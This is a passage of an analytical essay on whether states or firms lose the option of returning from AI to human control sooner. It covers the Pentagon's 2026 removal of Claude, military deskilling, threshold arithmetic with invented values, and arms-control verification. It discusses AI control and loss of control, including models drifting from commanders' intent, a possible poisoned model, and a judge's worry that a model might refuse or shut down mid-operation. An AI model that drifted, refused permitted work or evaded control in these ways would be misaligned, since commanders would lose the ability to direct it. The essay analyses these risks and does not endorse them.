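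For military staff the evidence is thinner. A contributor to Just Security, an online forum on law and security, notes that nearly every national-security job involves research and analysis, and that studies find these skills weakening in people who use generative AI. *Emerging Technologies And The Enduring Principles Of War In European Officer Education* raises the same concern about navigation, observation and deciding under uncertainty. In *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military*, published in Foreign Affairs in August 2026, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology considers how AI could affect human judgement as the Pentagon builds it into training as well as operations. Its use in training may matter more, because recruits who learn the job with AI lack the skills that officers trained without it can fall back on.

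People may also misjudge how much they have lost. Princeton researchers found that ordinary conversations with a popular chatbot made users more confident without bringing them closer to the truth, according to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026). A staff affected in the same way would overestimate h and learn its real value only after switching the system off.

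### Missing people and missing controls

Even a skilled staff can be too small to do the work by hand. A headquarters that used Maven to cut a targeting cell from 2,000 people to 20 would need nearly 2,000 more to go back to the old method, and a school that trained 200 a year would take about ten years to supply them. If a tenth of the people who once did the work by hand leave each year, 59% will remain after five years and 35% after ten.

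A military may also own equipment that nobody can operate by hand. The uncrewed jets that the United States first flew in 2025 have no cockpit, so an air force that bought them in place of crewed fighters could not put pilots in them. Software creates a similar but less visible problem when staff stop keeping the paper forms, radio procedures and map symbols of the old method.

Restoring a manual control is possible. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The crew had been using touch-screen controls. While shifting the throttles to another station, they shifted the steering too and then thought they had lost it. Two years later the Navy decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers. It had to refit them one by one, but it was replacing a part on ships that still had full crews.

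### Practising without the machine

Militaries have sometimes brought back a skill they had dropped. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation, which finds a ship's position from the sun and stars, in 2006 because satellite navigation was so much better. It resumed teaching it in 2015, as officers worried that an enemy could jam or hack the satellites. The gap was shorter than a naval career, so plenty of officers still remembered the method, and merchant mariners still learned it for their licences.

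The Navy recovered only a limited backup. The first new classes took about three hours, and a good navigator with a sextant can find a ship's position to within a mile or two, compared with a few metres by satellite. That is accurate enough to cross an ocean but not to aim a missile. In the formula, this backup raises h for some tasks and leaves it at zero for others.

American forces also train to work without links they normally depend on. The Air Force has jammed satellite navigation over Nevada during Red Flag, its large air-combat exercise, and Navy ships practise operating with their radars and radios off so that an enemy cannot detect them. Commanders accept the lost time because they expect an enemy to attack those links. The same argument would justify practising without AI, even in a military that trusts its software, since an enemy could cut a headquarters off from the data centre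 that runs its models.

Hawley and Mares describe how a Patriot battalion built skill in stages, with twelve levels of gunnery certification from basic to advanced and further training to maintain that skill. They want the advanced stages to include surprises that crews have not been briefed on. A targeting staff could do something similar by working without AI for five days every quarter, about 8% of its working year, against an opposing team that moved its launchers and set out decoys.

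Such drills take time away from getting better with the AI. Suppose they raised h from 0.3 to 0.5 but lowered a from 0.9 to 0.88. They would improve the military's overall chances if the probability of having to fight without AI was above about one in eleven. Below that, the military would do better to spend the time practicing with the AI. The drills would also let the military measure h, which any decision to switch off the AI depends on.

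### How the Pentagon removed Claude

The best evidence about R comes from 2026, when the Pentagon removed Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from its systems while American forces were fighting Iran. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and a version for national-security work since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Early in its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. A source told CBS News that the Pentagon mainly used Claude to sift intelligence reports, looking for patterns and summarising the reports faster than an analyst could.

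Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over contract terms. Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

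Pentagon officials replied that the law already prohibited the uses Anthropic feared, and that no supplier should hold a veto over the military. Washington Technology reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said on a podcast in March that he also worried about troops depending on a single untrustworthy tool, which a rogue developer might poison. No one disputed in court that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits on Claude's use and could not directly see how the military used it.

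On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger and indispensable. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

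Trump banned Anthropic from government systems about an hour before the deadline, with a six-month phase-out, and Hegseth's designation followed shortly after, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. The war with Iran began the next day. On 5 March the Pentagon confirmed that the designation was "effective immediately", Fortune (2026) reported. Yet it also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, a contradiction the company's lawyers raised in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

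### Why it took seven months

On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Only she could grant exemptions, and only for critical missions where "no viable alternative exists". She told commanders to start with systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (The Star, 2026), a Reuters report. The report also quoted a prediction of "a flurry of waiver requests", because contractors would struggle to confirm that their software contained none of Anthropic's code.

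Hegseth's six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August and Davies's 180-day deadline on 2 September. A second memo from Davies, dated 2 April, restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. Companies then had to find out where they were using Claude, which is difficult when one firm's program runs on another's and the user can't see either.

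The Pentagon could sign a deal with a replacement supplier much faster than it could install the replacement. OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of the ban, according to Scientific American, and later added surveillance limits like those Anthropic had wanted. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Stone (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, that generals also began calling small defence firms such as Smack Technologies, which had 19 employees.

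Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes him as saying that Maven had switched "months ago", and that its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Michael had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute and had reason to call the change a success. The Pentagon has published no comparison of targeting quality before and after.

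Two courts reached opposite results because Hegseth had used two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the designation under one of them was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the government now conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also found that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI suppliers, so her ruling did not require it to keep Claude.

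On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude posed a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of a "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down without warning and make important operations fail, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), another Reuters report. Anthropic said it disagreed and on 13 October asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

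Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), republished from the BBC, reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools and had moved the work to other models. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the report, says that according to the BBC's sources, Claude remained in use until early October, including in operations against Iran. A former defence official told the BBC that such tools are not plug-and-play and that removing them is painful. This is consistent with Michael's account if Claude had been removed from Maven but was still running in some of the remaining 10% of systems. The BBC's report came 220 days after Trump's order, 39 days more than Hegseth had allowed.

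### One model for another

The Pentagon replaced Claude with AI from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC story. The threshold for changing suppliers is much lower than the threshold for going back to people. If the new models gave the military a 0.85 chance of holding out, against 0.9 with the old one, the wartime threshold for the change would be 0.05 × 100 + 5, or 10, compared with 65 for going back to people. So the removal is good evidence that a state can drop a particular AI system during a war, but it is almost no evidence about whether a state could stop using AI altogether.

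It is also a weak test of premise (5) because the Pentagon did not remove Claude for misdirecting strikes or ignoring orders. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from its government users about Claude's performance, apart from the argument over limits. Hegseth and the appeals court feared that Claude might one day refuse or stop. That would be a kind of agency loss, but it had not happened, and political leaders made the decision, not commanders who had found a fault.

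The change was also less risky because Iran was much weaker than the United States. A few months of slower or clumsier analysis were unlikely to make American forces lose the war. Analysts cited by 吳 worry that removing a mature tool and starting again with another could mean losing experience and flexibility in a contest with China, where the gap between a and h would be wider.

Returning the work to people would probably take longer than seven months. The Pentagon had several companies ready to sell it a substitute, but no reserve of analysts ready to handle a thousand potential targets a day. Going back would also have required the same search through contractors' software, plus recruiting and training analysts.

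Michael drew a different lesson: relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind. Using several should make the next change faster. It could also help a military notice drift, if staff gave the same intelligence to two models and examined the cases where they disagreed, though it would not reveal a fault that the models shared. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, judges hearing the appeal dwelt on the unpredictability of AI models in general, and Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Her description applies to ChatGPT and Grok as well as Claude.

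A choice of suppliers doesn't improve h either. At the conference where Michael spoke in September, another official told Vincent about a new rule that nobody on their team may bring work into the official's office without having run it through AI at least once.

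## Whether states lose the choice sooner than firms

Like the official, a company manager might accept only work that staff have run through AI. Companies also adopt AI because their rivals have, and one that went back to relying only on people might lose its customers. Commercial pressure could therefore remove the option to exit for firms, much as security pressure does for states. Either kind of organisation has lost the choice when going back would harm it more than any agency loss it is likely to suffer.

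### The case for each

One argument that states lose the choice sooner than firms is that they have more at stake. When a company closes, its workers can look for other jobs, but a country that loses a war may lose land, its government and many of its people. Companies can also buy a rival's product and see its prices, whereas armies hide what their systems can do, so military planners tend to assume the worst. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could study the same evidence and disagree about who was ahead. Finally, a government can order every company in an industry to keep people in a particular task, so that none of them loses by obeying, but nobody can give that order to every army.

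One argument that firms lose the choice first is that they face their rivals more often. A shop with higher costs loses sales the same day. An army can go thirty years without fighting an equal, and in that time nobody may discover that its methods are out of date. Militaries also change slowly. Scharre, who fears machine-speed war, still thought in December 2025 that the shift might take several decades.

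*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes competitive pressure on both firms and states without saying which is under more. It argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system ever seizes power, because machines would become the more competitive choice in one role after another. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". Countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation "might find themselves at a significant disadvantage in international relations". They allow that firms and states could change at different rates, but they expect a loss of control in one area to spread to the others.

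### Waltz's bet on Uganda

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz compared states, which have no government above them, to firms in a market. Firms create market pressures without intending to, and every firm has to respond to them. Those that copy the most successful firms tend to do better. Waltz argued that states likewise imitate the military methods of the strongest states. After Prussia and its German allies beat France in 1871, armies across Europe copied the Prussian general staff.

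Waltz also saw a large difference, writing that "few states die; many firms do." He asked whether the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Egypt, Thailand and Uganda would be around in a hundred years, or Ford, IBM, Shell, Unilever and the tractor maker Massey-Ferguson. He bet on the states, perhaps even on Uganda. Forty-seven years later, the Soviet Union no longer exists, Massey-Ferguson survives only as another company's brand, and the other nine remain.

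Waltz's firms were giants, though, and most firms are not. About 8% of American firms close in a typical year, and at that rate half of any group of firms would be gone in a little over eight years. In *State Death*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal writes that half the countries on a map of 1816 have since disappeared, but that took nearly two centuries, a rate of less than 0.4% a year. Firms have therefore closed more than twenty times as often as states have died. Many of those closures had nothing to do with competition, since owners also retire or sell, but even if only a quarter were failures, firms would have failed more than five times as often as states died.

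Few states have died since 1945, and Fazal credits an international norm against conquest, which the United States has upheld. But according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, the political scientist Douglas Lemke finds in a recent book that the norm seems to have protected unrecognised territories, such as Somaliland, more than sovereign states. Lemke also finds that losing a war raises a state's risk of dying.

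How states died matters as much as how often they died. If states disappeared because their armies failed to keep up, they would be under the same kind of selection as firms. But Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that the most vulnerable states were buffers, which lie between two rivals. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer and grow stronger, and neither can convincingly promise to leave it alone. Poland, for example, disappeared in 1795 largely because of its neighbours.

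It can be hard to tell whether a state fell because of military weakness or bad luck, as Hanover shows. In 1866 Prussia, whose infantry had a rifle they could reload lying down, gathered its armies quickly by railway and beat Austria and most of the other German states in seven weeks. It then annexed Hanover. A better army might have saved Hanover, but the kingdom also had the bad luck to lie between Prussia's eastern and western provinces.

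The low death rate removes one reason to think that states face stronger pressure than firms, but it does not undermine Waltz's main point about imitation, because states can copy each other out of fear even if few of them die. Their fear also depends on what they expect rivals to do. John Mearsheimer, another leading realist, argues in *Reckless States and Realism* that Waltz's theory lets states behave recklessly, which would make the world more competitive than the theory describes. A government that thinks its rival may hand a war to unreliable software cannot count on the rival's caution, even if caution would be wiser for both.

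### Tests, budgets and who pays

Frequent tests push firms towards AI, but firms also learn from them when AI is not working. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 its chief executive conceded that quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting people again, while keeping the assistant. It could hire again because its customers complained and many people already knew how to do the job.

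A military cannot count on either condition. The Patriot missile system kept an inflated reputation for twelve years after the Gulf War because no enemy tested it in that time. An army also cannot hire trained targeting staff from a competitor. Firms might lose that option too. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to stop investing in a skill once they believe AI will take it over, even before it does. A firm that regretted automating could then find that no other employer had kept trained people either.

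Militaries can afford a human backup more easily than firms can because they have what economists call a "soft budget", meaning they expect somebody else to cover their losses. Suppose a military kept 2,000 analysts trained to find targets by hand, at $150,000 a year each. That would cost $300 million, or about 0.03% of a trillion-dollar defence budget. A company with a 5% profit margin that spent 5% of its revenue on a similar backup would have no profit left, and a rival without one could undercut it. A soft budget also lets a military keep buying AI that does not work, because it has no sales to lose.

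A military with a soft budget may still not spend the money on people. The Pentagon cut the staff who worked to reduce civilian harm although they cost very little by its standards, and enemy pressure did not cause the cut.

The people who make a decision are often not the ones who bear its consequences, and this is truer in a war than in a company. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and a founder who dislikes AI can run a small, slow firm or close it. A general who switches off a targeting system risks the lives of soldiers and civilians who had no say. If an enemy launcher that the software would have found kills thirty of them, their families will ask why the system was off. If the system is left on and is slightly misdirected, nobody will give the general a comparable list of the harm it did by ignoring better targets.

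Leaders can also have their own reason to prefer machines. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if leaders can control them, do not challenge authority out of personal conviction as human officials sometimes do. Governments have always depended on soldiers and police who could refuse to fire on a crowd. An autocrat who fears a coup more than an invasion might therefore want to replace officers with software even without pressure from a foreign rival. Company owners may also prefer a workforce that can't strike, but the law and competition from other employers limit how they can treat their current workers.

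### States that did not copy

Some states survive without adopting what the strongest armies use. Michael Horowitz explains why in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). His adoption-capacity theory holds that the spread of an innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. Aircraft carriers required a lot of both, and by the Second World War only the United States, Japan and Britain had large carrier fleets. When an innovation needs little money but much reorganisation, new organisations can overtake established ones, which have more habits to give up.

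A state that cannot adopt an innovation can look for an ally, stay neutral, or find a different way to beat the new weapon. France took the third course against the English longbow. A strong archer took years to train, so in 1363 Edward III ordered Englishmen to practise archery on holidays, and France could not quickly copy a population that had been practising since childhood. The French lost badly at Agincourt in 1415, but they went on to win the war, and their cannon destroyed the English army at Castillon in 1453.

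AI has some features of both kinds of innovation. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, and a small country can buy the same drones as a large one. Using them well is harder. In the Air Force's planning experiments, for example, a company had to prepare all the data by hand. Horowitz's theory therefore predicts uneven adoption. A young army at war, like Ukraine's, may change quickly, while a large one at peace takes years to reorganize.

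A state's protection from attack also matters. Iceland belongs to NATO and has no army of its own, so it doesn't face the question of going back to human command. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has survived without one. Neutrality worked for Switzerland in both world wars but not for Belgium, which lay on Germany's best route into France. Nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike offer stronger protection than any of these, as the earlier discussion of submarines showed, but only nine states have nuclear weapons of any kind.

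Alliances can also increase the pressure to adopt AI-assisted command. Fujimoto and Benz describe how the United States has extended its plan for an AI-assisted joint command network to its main allies. An ally that wanted to keep a slower, human headquarters would have to explain how its forces could fight alongside its allies' forces.

Some firms are also protected from competitive pressure. A town's water company cannot lose its customers to a faster one, and a drug company with a patent can survive some inefficiency for years. Doctors and lawyers work under licensing rules that reserve certain tasks for people. Most small companies have no such protection, which is one reason so many close.

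### The same formula for a firm and a state

The previous section's threshold for going back to people, w(a − h)V + R, can also apply to firms. Here w is 1 because a firm competes every year, a and h are its chances of staying in business with AI and with only people, and R is again the cost of switching.

The table gives invented values for several cases. V is always 100 and represents defeat for a state or closure for a firm. Agency loss is on the same scale.

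| Case | w | a | h | R | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm where AI helps only a little | 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 3 | 5 |
| State at peace | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 5 | 8 |
| Firm in an ordinary competitive industry | 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 3 | 13 |
| State with a threatening neighbour | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 5 | 17 |
| State at war | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 5 | 65 |
| High-speed trading firm | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3 | 93 |

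With these numbers, the ordinary firm has less freedom to switch off its AI than a state at peace, because the firm is certain to face a contest and the state is unlikely to. This holds even though AI improves the firm's chance of surviving a contest by only 10 percentage points and the state's by 60. At an agency loss of 10, the state would switch its AI off and the firm would keep it.

Any one of three changes would reverse that order and give the state the higher threshold: a chance of war above about 13% a year, a benefit to the firm below 5 percentage points, or a switching cost above 10 for the state. The last is plausible if the state has let its trained staff go and would need years to replace them.

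Lack of skill does not by itself reverse the order. Even if people alone had no chance in a war (h = 0), the peacetime threshold would rise only to 9.5.

Secrecy also affects the threshold mainly in wartime. Suppose people alone would have a 0.7 chance of holding out if the enemy's AI is mediocre and a 0.2 chance if it is excellent, and intelligence officers think there is a one in four chance that it is excellent. Then h averages 0.575, and the wartime threshold is 37.5. A planner who assumes the worst sets h at 0.2, which doubles the threshold to 75. In peacetime the same assumption raises it only from about 6.6 to 8.5.

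These thresholds measure each organisation's agency loss against its own survival, but the absolute amounts matter more for judging how much damage AI could do before somebody switches it off. If losing a war did a thousand times as much harm as the closure of a firm, the state at peace would tolerate 8,000 units of harm on the firm's scale, while the ordinary firm would tolerate 13. A state may keep the ability to return to human control for longer than a firm does and still tolerate far more harm before using it.

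A firm's threshold changes slowly, but a state's rises suddenly when a war begins. A military can't train in that week the staff it could have trained over the previous five years. A government that waits to decide until it knows whether there will be a war will probably do so when the threshold is highest.

### How far each has gone

If security pressure were much stronger than commercial pressure, armies should be adopting AI well ahead of companies. For office work, the two seem to be moving at a similar pace. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon website that gives staff access to commercial chatbots, reached 1.5 million users in six months (Nichols, 2026, *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*). That is about half of the Pentagon's roughly three million service members, reservists and civilians. In a Gallup survey some months earlier, in the third quarter of 2025, 45% of American employees said they used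 AI at work at least a few times a year.

Surveys that count companies instead of people give very different estimates of AI use. The US Census Bureau found in the summer of 2025 that a little under 10% of American firms had recently used AI to produce goods or services. In a McKinsey survey that year, nearly nine in ten organisations said they regularly used AI in at least one part of their business. The Census Bureau's sample includes many tiny firms, while McKinsey's respondents come mostly from larger ones. AI use has grown since, but the two surveys' estimates would still differ.

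None of these figures measures whether an organisation could stop using AI. An officer who uses a chatbot to shorten a memo, for example, can still write the next one herself. Nichols argues that "use" is the wrong goal. He wants commanders to treat AI agents as subordinates, qualify them on real missions and run them on models their units control. That would make a unit less dependent on its supplier but more dependent on AI. He admits that the agents' abilities are uneven. In one set of tests he cites, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts, yet twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older could do.

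The Pentagon's plans for weapons better indicate how dependent it may become. The Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced in September is meant to put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Each service will also set up its own component, as Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. According to Vincent, the team creating the command had until 4 December to direct the services on career fields for robotics, and must send President Trump a choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The new career fields matter because they determine what the next generation of soldiers will know how to do.

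Congress must authorise a new unified command. If legislation does not arrive, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo Vincent obtained. A year would be slow for a company starting a new division, but it is quick for the Pentagon. US Cyber Command, set up in 2009, became a full unified command only in 2018. Hegseth named the project after Agincourt, where English longbows beat a larger French army, but Vincent points out that he left out France's eventual victory in the war.

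China is the rival that American planners have most in mind, and it publishes much less. Its 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". At a parade in Beijing in September 2025 its army displayed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines, but outsiders could not see how much of the work a person does. There is no Chinese equivalent of the GenAI.mil figure, so nobody outside can tell whether China's military has gone further than its own companies or the Pentagon. This uncertainty gives American planners a reason to assume that it has. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, and they warn that American haste could provoke it.

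### Limits without an enforcer

Firms can escape a race when a government imposes the same rule on all of them. American airlines must have at least two pilots in the cockpit, so none can undercut the others by flying with one. Trading halts work the same way. Companies can lobby against such rules or move abroad, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that firms will fund the lobbying with money earned from AI. But officials can still fine or close a company that breaks the rules.

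States would have to agree on limits. The main attempt to agree limits on autonomous weapons has run for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of experts had a mandate to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", as quoted by UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript, before a November conference where states could decide to negotiate a treaty.

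Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed opening negotiations. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the text began as a plan to "negotiate" a binding protocol. By the early hours of Saturday 21 November, it had become a plan to negotiate an "instrument" with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by 3:30 that morning.

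ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he has a reason to stress the failure. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that others would see it less favourably. Both descriptions fit, because the text continues the talks but lets any state stop them.

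Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other states did for landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. Such promises can also weaken when the danger of war rises. In 2025 Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because they thought they might need the weapon they had given up in quieter times. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed.

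An agreement between two rivals would not need the consent of 128 governments. A government that will not give up AI alone can still insist that its rival keep people in control, and accept the same demand in return. This is in its own interest, because if the rival's software drifted from its commanders' intent, the rival's leaders might want to stop an attack and be unable to. Most arms control requires a state to give up something useful, but this agreement would require it to keep control of its own forces, which its leaders should want anyway. The understanding that Bessent described after Trump and Xi met in November is a vague version of such an agreement.

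Each side would still be tempted to cheat. A government that secretly kept its software would face an enemy without any, a better position than it could reach honestly. It might also cheat reluctantly, because it suspected the other side of cheating.

Checking compliance would be difficult. Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem with a 1987 treaty that banned one Russian missile, the SS-20, but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts built equipment to tell the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has a similar instrument for software. A drone that waits for a person's approval can be physically identical to one that doesn't, and an officer could change the setting after the inspectors left.

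Inspectors could look for indirect signs. If a unit of ten people launches 100 drones at once, its people are not flying them one by one. Inspectors could also time responses, because a reply within two seconds leaves no room for a human decision. But a cheat could program the software to wait half a minute, and timing evidence mostly appears once the shooting has begun. Even an honest count of operators would show only that people were present, and the approvals in Gaza and Iran suggest that people who are present may not check the machine's proposals.

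Logs of each decision would be better evidence, but they would reveal how a military picks its targets, which is what it most wants to hide. This is less of a problem for companies, since a regulator can inspect their records without passing them to a competitor.

Rivals could also enforce limits themselves. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid for dominance in AI. The threat of sabotage might deter a single huge project in a known data centre. It is poorly suited to targeting software, because an army can run copies in hundreds of places, and an attack on its command system during a crisis could start the war that the limit was meant to prevent.

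Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for binding limits, and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of reductions. Two militaries could tell each other which kinds of system always wait for a person, or set up a line for reporting malfunctions. Such steps require little trust, but they wouldn't lower either side's threshold by much, because each would still expect to face the other's AI.

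### Where the choice goes first

Whether states lose the choice sooner than firms depends on the kind of work, and an organisation can lose it in one kind without losing it in others. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. For example, a navy that cannot do without an automatic gun may still decide where its ships go.

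In the fastest tasks, states lost the choice of relying on human control before firms did. The US Navy put the Phalanx gun into service in 1980, some twenty years before high-speed trading programs became common. Professional trading firms and defenders against supersonic missiles now have about equally little chance of going back to human control. A trading firm is worse off in that it competes every day, while a warship may never meet a missile, but the firm can leave the business with its staff unharmed.

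In analysis, programming and administration, firms are likely to lose the option of falling back on people before militaries do. Firms compete constantly and cannot easily pay for staff they seldom use, while a military at peace can keep such staff if its leaders choose to. The exceptions are firms with few competitors and militaries that cut their own staff to save money, copying the companies they buy from.

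At the front in a long war between equals, states lose the choice to fall back on humans sooner than almost any firm. Ukraine and Russia already depend on drones and the software that manages them, and each expects the other to exploit any pause. Even there the loss is partial, because fibre-optic cables and human pilots are still widely used. The states most likely to lose the choice next are those beside a powerful rival, with little land to retreat into and no nuclear weapons or reliable allies. A small state in that position could have less freedom than a large company long before a war starts, because its yearly chance of war is high and it would have little time to rebuild a human staff.

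A state can also lose the choice through its companies. An army might keep its gunners trained to work by hand, yet buy its shells from a factory that has automated its scheduling, as have the factory's suppliers. Nobody in the defence ministry would have decided this, and the army's exercises would not reveal it unless they included the factory. The Pentagon met a small example of the problem in 2026, when some contractors could not tell whether their programs contained Claude.

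States can keep human control longest over decisions about whether to fight, what to fight for and when to stop. These decisions take days or weeks, so a government loses little by making them slightly more slowly than its rival. A country whose submarines would survive an attack also loses little by taking longer to decide on a nuclear launch. Competition puts pressure on all of a company's decisions sooner than this, except perhaps whether to stay in business.
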